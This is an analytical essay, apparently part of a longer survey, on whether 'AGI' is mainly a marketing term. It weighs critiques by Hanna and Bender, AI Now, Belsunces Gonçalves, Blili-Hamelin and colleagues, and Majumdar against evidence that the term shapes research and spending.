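That kind of disagreement can be settled by checking what happens. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts did, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor would give two to nine years, with AGI arriving between 2028 and 2035. A record on short forecasts may not carry over to long ones, especially if the last few abilities turn out to be the hardest. But the leaders' record is a good reason to give their dates more weight than their commercial interests would otherwise suggest, and to suspect that the panel's 2050 is too late.

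## The charge that AGI is a marketing term

Critics complain that companies use the term "AGI" only to sell products and raise money, and that it leads researchers towards a bad goal. At least one of these complaints must be overstated, because a term that did nothing but help companies sell and raise money couldn't also mislead researchers. Other critics say the term has no clear meaning until someone adds a test or a list of tasks.

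### Whose interests the definitions serve

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it. They say the term inspires awe, as "AI" did before advertisers overused it, and that this awe helps companies attract investment and avoid accountability.

The critics' best example is the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to define AGI by $100 billion in profit, which protected Microsoft as an investor. Their other examples are weaker. Mark Zuckerberg said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, which shows that Meta's goal was vague but not that Meta gained from the vagueness. OpenAI's charter set a condition for AGI that the company's own products plainly did not meet for years.

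No definition could count against Hanna and Bender's theory if they treated both hard and easy definitions as evidence for it. A hard definition sets a distant goal, which suits a company that is raising money to reach it, and an easy one suits a company that wants to announce AGI. A fairer test is whether people keep to a definition when it becomes inconvenient. By that test, the charge fits Jensen Huang of Nvidia much better than Shane Legg. Huang used one definition in March 2026 and none in September, and both times concluded that AGI had arrived. Legg's definition has barely changed since 2008, although he has since co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google.

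Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI shape policy. They have direct evidence for one example, Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American data centres. Masayoshi Son, one of its main backers, said at the announcement that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Their other example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. They don't show that promises of AGI persuaded anyone to vote for it, and the Senate removed the ban that summer by 99 votes to 1.

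### AGI in OpenAI's fundraising

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, makes the charge most bluntly. Its *AI Generated Business* (2024), by the journalist Brian Merchant, says that by 2024 AGI had become "purely a marketing term, disconnected entirely from the research sphere".

Merchant's main evidence is a timeline of OpenAI's announcements. When it launched in 2015, the company wrote of "human-level AI". It made AGI central to its charter in April 2018, two months after announcing that Elon Musk was leaving and that it was looking for more funders. It put AGI in the headline when it announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In May 2024, when the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced a safety committee and a new model on its "path to AGI".

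The pattern is suggestive, but OpenAI's announcement of the biggest deal on the timeline, Microsoft's $10 billion commitment in January 2023, didn't mention AGI. OpenAI's stated mission is also to build AGI, so it will tend to mention AGI when it announces money for that mission. To show that OpenAI used the term mainly to raise money, Merchant would have had to check how often it appeared in announcements unrelated to money or scandal.

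Merchant's best example of AGI as a sales label is MavenAGI, a company that uses OpenAI's models to automate customer support. But one company's name can't show that the term had lost all connection with research, and DeepMind's researchers had proposed their levels of AGI only the year before. The computer graphics researcher Andrew Glassner is more careful. In *Tech Words Mean Anything (and Nothing)* (2026), he mentally replaces "AGI" with the nonsense word "bopperousness", but only outside technical papers.

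A later chapter, the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), adds that fears of AGI have promoted the industry as much as promises have. According to the earlier report, a manager who hears that a technology might overpower humanity may conclude that it can also handle routine work such as invoices. Merchant accepts that many people at OpenAI sincerely believe in the risks, but thinks the fears help sell the product either way. They may, but the same fears also led to laws and safety rules that cost the companies money, so their net effect on the industry is hard to judge.

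### Promises that nobody can check

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a fuller account of how AGI attracts investment. Ordinary hype about a new product tends to collapse when the product arrives and disappoints, especially if it has one definite use, as insulin does, because everyone can see whether it works. AGI has no definite use or arrival date, so its promoters can survive a disappointment by changing the promise, and investors who are afraid of missing out keep investing. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype" and lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, including what AGI is, when it will arrive and how it will make money.

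The same uncertainty allegedly helps companies influence regulation. An executive who warns of an unknown danger can also offer to manage it. Sam Altman, for example, warned the US Senate about advanced AI in 2023, while another of his companies, Worldcoin, was offering an identity system for the age of AI.

The paper relies on selected public statements and documents, and its evidence isn't always accurate. It places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's testimony, although the letter came out in March and he testified in May. More importantly, the evidence shows that grand promises coincided with large investments, but not that the promises attracted the money. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, but it also had a very popular product. AI Now reports that OpenAI's sales were already running at $3.4 billion a year in June 2024.

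Companies with a promise and no product are a better test of the charge. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a Wall Street Journal article from March 2025 about Ilya Sutskever's start-up, which was valued at $30 billion less than a year after he founded it, though it had released nothing. Investors clearly weren't paying for existing sales, but they may have been betting on Sutskever's record as a scientist.

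Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, which doesn't fit some of the predictions. Legg's 2011 estimate, one of the paper's own examples, was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In November 2026 he gave a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, so his date hadn't moved in 15 years. Greg Brockman and Huang said AGI had already arrived. The theory fits the change in vocabulary better. It predicts that promoters of a vague technology will rename the promise when they need to, and several companies now promise superintelligence.

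### A bad goal for research

Sixteen researchers make the opposite complaint, that the term influences science too much. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that they think AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | Press reports that mention AGI as if everyone agreed on what it was |
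| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make results impossible to refute | Calling it "imagination" when a model links objects to a wider scene |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A technical definition hides a choice about what matters | Formulas for "universal intelligence" |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | "It's general" replaces a decision about what a system is for | Papers that never define "general", which has at least eight meanings in the field |
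| Normalized exclusion | Few people get a say in the goal | Research that only companies with enormous computing power can do |

These problems are real, but most of them are also common in narrow AI. Researchers chased top scores in image recognition long before anyone marketed AGI. The paper argues only that AGI aggravates these problems. It gives examples but doesn't check whether the problems are worse in AGI research than in other AI research.

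Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, to pursue many of them at once, and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They accept that DeepMind's levels avoid the illusion of consensus, but doubt that careful definitions can overcome what the public already associates with the term. The press accounts that presented Brockman's personal opinion as a declaration by OpenAI support this doubt.

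They propose that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a better aim than AGI, but it is even vaguer and would be at least as easy to use in marketing. OpenAI already says it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity.

### Settling the definition before the claim

The June 2026 paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* starts from the view that "AGI" doesn't refer to any single thing. Waiting for better AI won't settle the matter, because people who count different achievements can look at the same machine and reach different verdicts. The paper proposes a procedure for examining a definition before anyone uses it to judge a system:

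1. Record the definition, its source and its date.
2. Identify what it counts as the achievement, such as performance on tasks, replacing workers, a position on a scale, a profile of mental abilities or efficient learning.
3. Rate it low, partial or high on five questions, and give reasons. Can a system fail it? Does it fix a broad range of tasks in advance? Does it state whether the system must act on its own? Does it specify the standard, such as which humans to compare with? Does it keep the same meaning over time?
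4. Record separately who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies a pass, who can check or appeal, and who may change the rules.
5. Publish the ratings and this record side by side, without a total score, so that a precise definition can't hide a conflict of interest.

The paper rates these definitions as follows.

| Definition | Can be failed | Fixed breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
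|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

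The paper then examines the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds only if one judges by task performance and accepts the claimant's choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with a well-educated adult, but they require a match in every domain, which those systems didn't achieve. The claim therefore combines the impressive comparison used in a strict definition with the lower threshold of a lenient one.

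Another verdict in the paper shows why verdicts need dates. The best competition entry of 2025 scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which counted against the claim that AGI had been achieved by Chollet's standard. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Under the procedure, this result affects the verdict based on Chollet's standard but not the other verdict.

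One person chose and rated all the definitions, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The procedure also leaves the choice between definitions to public institutions, which would have to justify it. According to the paper, its standards are meant for official verdicts, and people who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate a vaguer term.

### Generality and the choice of tasks

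Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a mathematical version of the complaint. A system's average score depends on how often each kind of task comes up:

$$G_\mu(A)=\sum_{\tau}\mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau,A)$$

Here μ(τ) is the share of task τ in the mix, and Π(τ, A) is how well system A does that task with a fixed amount of time, computing power and other resources.

Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 10% of household repairs, and that AGI requires 80% overall. If nine tasks in ten are office work, the system scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5% and passes. If nine in ten are repairs, the same system scores 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 10% = 18.5% and fails. Majumdar's full definition has other conditions, such as learning and transferring skills, but they also depend on the mix of tasks.

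The claim "this system is AGI" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the tasks. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI's date a "category error" when they don't specify them. The argument doesn't apply to forecasts with a published list of tasks, such as those on Metaculus, and Majumdar accepts that progress on specified tasks is meaningful. Many useful words also depend on a further detail. Whether a flat is "affordable", for example, depends on a person's income.

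Two other kinds of claim don't require choosing a mix of tasks. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, its average is at least as high whatever the mix. And a system that passes every task on a list will pass any mixture of them. Majumdar proves something close to this, that a system's lowest average over all possible mixes equals its score on its worst task, or 10% in the example. Legg's proposed test requires a pass on every task, so someone has to list the tasks but nobody has to decide how common each one is.

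Majumdar also overstates some results, such as the claim that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. The proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails none in the current mix, more than 5% of the mix has to change.

According to another theorem, no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This matters to anyone who hopes to prove generality over endless possible tasks, but much less to an examiner with a finite list of tasks and a time limit, who can run the system on each one and count the passes.

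### Directions to a vague destination

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, defends vague goals by comparing the pursuit of AGI to a drive from Chicago to the Bay Area. The driver can head west before choosing between Oakland and San Jose, and needs an exact address only near the end.

The comparison explains well how the term could be useful in 2005. Researchers who disagreed about the exact goal could still agree that a program which only played chess was not on the way there. By the same reasoning, the term is less useful now, because when Brockman says that AGI has arrived and others disagree, they are arguing about the exact address. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could also object that the travellers never agreed on a region. A machine that replaces workers and one that helps them may need different designs from the start, just as travellers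 to Miami and San Francisco take different roads out of Chicago.

History also gives some support to the use of vague terms, which can bring researchers together without leading them to the right method. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the phrase "artificial intelligence" because he was "trying to get money" for the Dartmouth workshop. Bender concludes that it was a marketing term from its first use. But the money and the name helped to start a real field of research. That field then neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades and invested heavily in systems of hand-written rules.

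A word can help sell a product and still describe it. "Waterproof" helps sell watches, and a customer can check the claim in a sink. To show that AGI is only a marketing term, a critic has to show that companies profit from it and also that the company using it has given it no meaning that could be checked.

### Evidence of a goal

One sign that a term names a goal is that a company using the term can have a product that fails to meet it. DeepMind's researchers met this test in 2023, when they placed Google's own chatbot at the lowest of their levels of AGI. MavenAGI's name sets no condition, so a customer could never find that the software falls short of it. A condition is more convincing if someone outside the company decides whether the product meets it.

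A stable definition is another sign that the term is more than marketing, since a seller can always claim success by changing the definition. OpenAI's charter has kept the same wording since 2018, but the company has used other definitions alongside it. People can also keep vague wording while changing what they mean by it. Some changes are legitimate, as when ARC Prize openly replaces its benchmarks and applies the new ones to future results, rather than changing a definition after seeing who passed.

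The most informative evidence is whether the term affects what a company builds. IBM put its "cognitive" label on mainframe software that was decades old, so the label can't have influenced the design. OpenAI is a harder case. In 2016, one of its main goals was a household robot. By its own account, it estimated in early 2017 how much computing power AGI would need and concluded it would have to raise billions of dollars a year. OpenAI published this account during its dispute with Musk, when it had reason to defend its move away from being a pure nonprofit. But it did spend the money, mostly on ever-larger general models, and it began years before ChatGPT gave it much to sell.

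Peter Voss's company Aigo changed course more abruptly when it removed the hand-written rules from its commercial chatbot to return to work on AGI. It was also looking for a funding partner, but if it had wanted AGI only as a sales label, it could have kept the rules and the customers.

None of this shows that AGI is a good goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the goal because it affects what people build, so the more OpenAI's spending followed from its pursuit of AGI, the more their objection matters.
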